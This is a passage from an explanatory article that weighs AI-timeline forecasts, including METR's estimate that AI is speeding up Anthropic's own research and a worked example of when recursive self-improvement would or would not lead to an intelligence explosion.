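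The result depends heavily on how much AI already speeds up work, which nobody knows well. A METR study found a speed-up factor of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey at Anthropic, the average answer was 4. Starting from 1.2 would move the date to May 2029, while starting from 4 would move it to September 2027.

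Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts differ enough to be tested against each other. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an automated coder by April 2030, and Lifland gave about 50%. If none exists by then, the evidence will favour Lifland's forecast by about 5 to 1, but if one does, it will favour Kokotajlo's by only about 1.8 to 1.

The forecasts moved again in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. This is an AI so good that a company would choose it alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

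### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The main reason for the November revision was a report about Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that the company's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

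This is more relevant to an intelligence explosion than most of the scorecard. The scenario's central claim is that AI will accelerate AI research. Revenue and data centres could grow as predicted whether or not AI will soon improve itself, so their growth is only weak evidence for that claim, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, which put uplift five months ahead of the scenario. In February, uplift had been one of the scenario's worst results. Part of this reversal must be real, since the models improved greatly in between, but part may come from using a different kind of evidence. In August, the authors' own model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions. The finding therefore also counts against using that model for the next forecast,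 even though its error was to be too cautious.

The estimate is also fragile. It rests partly on an index of test scores, on which Anthropic's progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other companies' models lowered the factor to 1.4, and different analysis choices gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with no lasting change in speed. The case for continuing acceleration depends on models that Anthropic had not released. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which were a new type of system and not a sign that AI was improving itself.

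Studies of particular research tasks give mixed results. In August, Halstead cited preliminary, unpublished results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in "research taste", or judgement about which research to pursue, on tasks with checkable answers. But when METR gave Claude Mythos 5 a more open-ended research task, the model chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects that last several weeks.

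In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to speed up a training program as much as people with the older Opus 4.6 did in eight. That is a large improvement, but it comes from a pilot with one task whose result is easy to measure. The systems do worse when success is harder to define. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests they looked at useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

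Even a large speed-up does not guarantee an explosion, because research may get harder. Suppose each new generation of AI makes research 1.5 times as fast, while the next generation takes 1.2 times as much work. Each generation then takes 1.2/1.5, or 80%, of the time of the one before. If the first takes six months, infinitely many generations fit into 30 months, and progress explodes until something else limits it. If research instead becomes 1.2 times as fast and the work grows 1.5 times, each generation takes 25% longer than the last, and progress slows even though AI keeps making researchers faster.

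A single measurement of the speed-up cannot distinguish these cases, because an evaluator also needs to know how quickly research is getting harder. METR reported no strong diminishing returns or bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration. However, Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version, along with most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help competitors. METR's conclusion deserves more weight than a company's statement about itself, but outsiders cannot check the most important part of it.

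The forecasts for 2027 will also be hard to score. One depends on whether a company would rather keep its AI than the world's best researchers, which no company is likely to test. Lifland and colleagues also give a clearer target, a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. But their expectation for 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and the same article calls for a pause or a much slower pace. If governments and companies follow that advice, nobody will find out whether the forecast was right.
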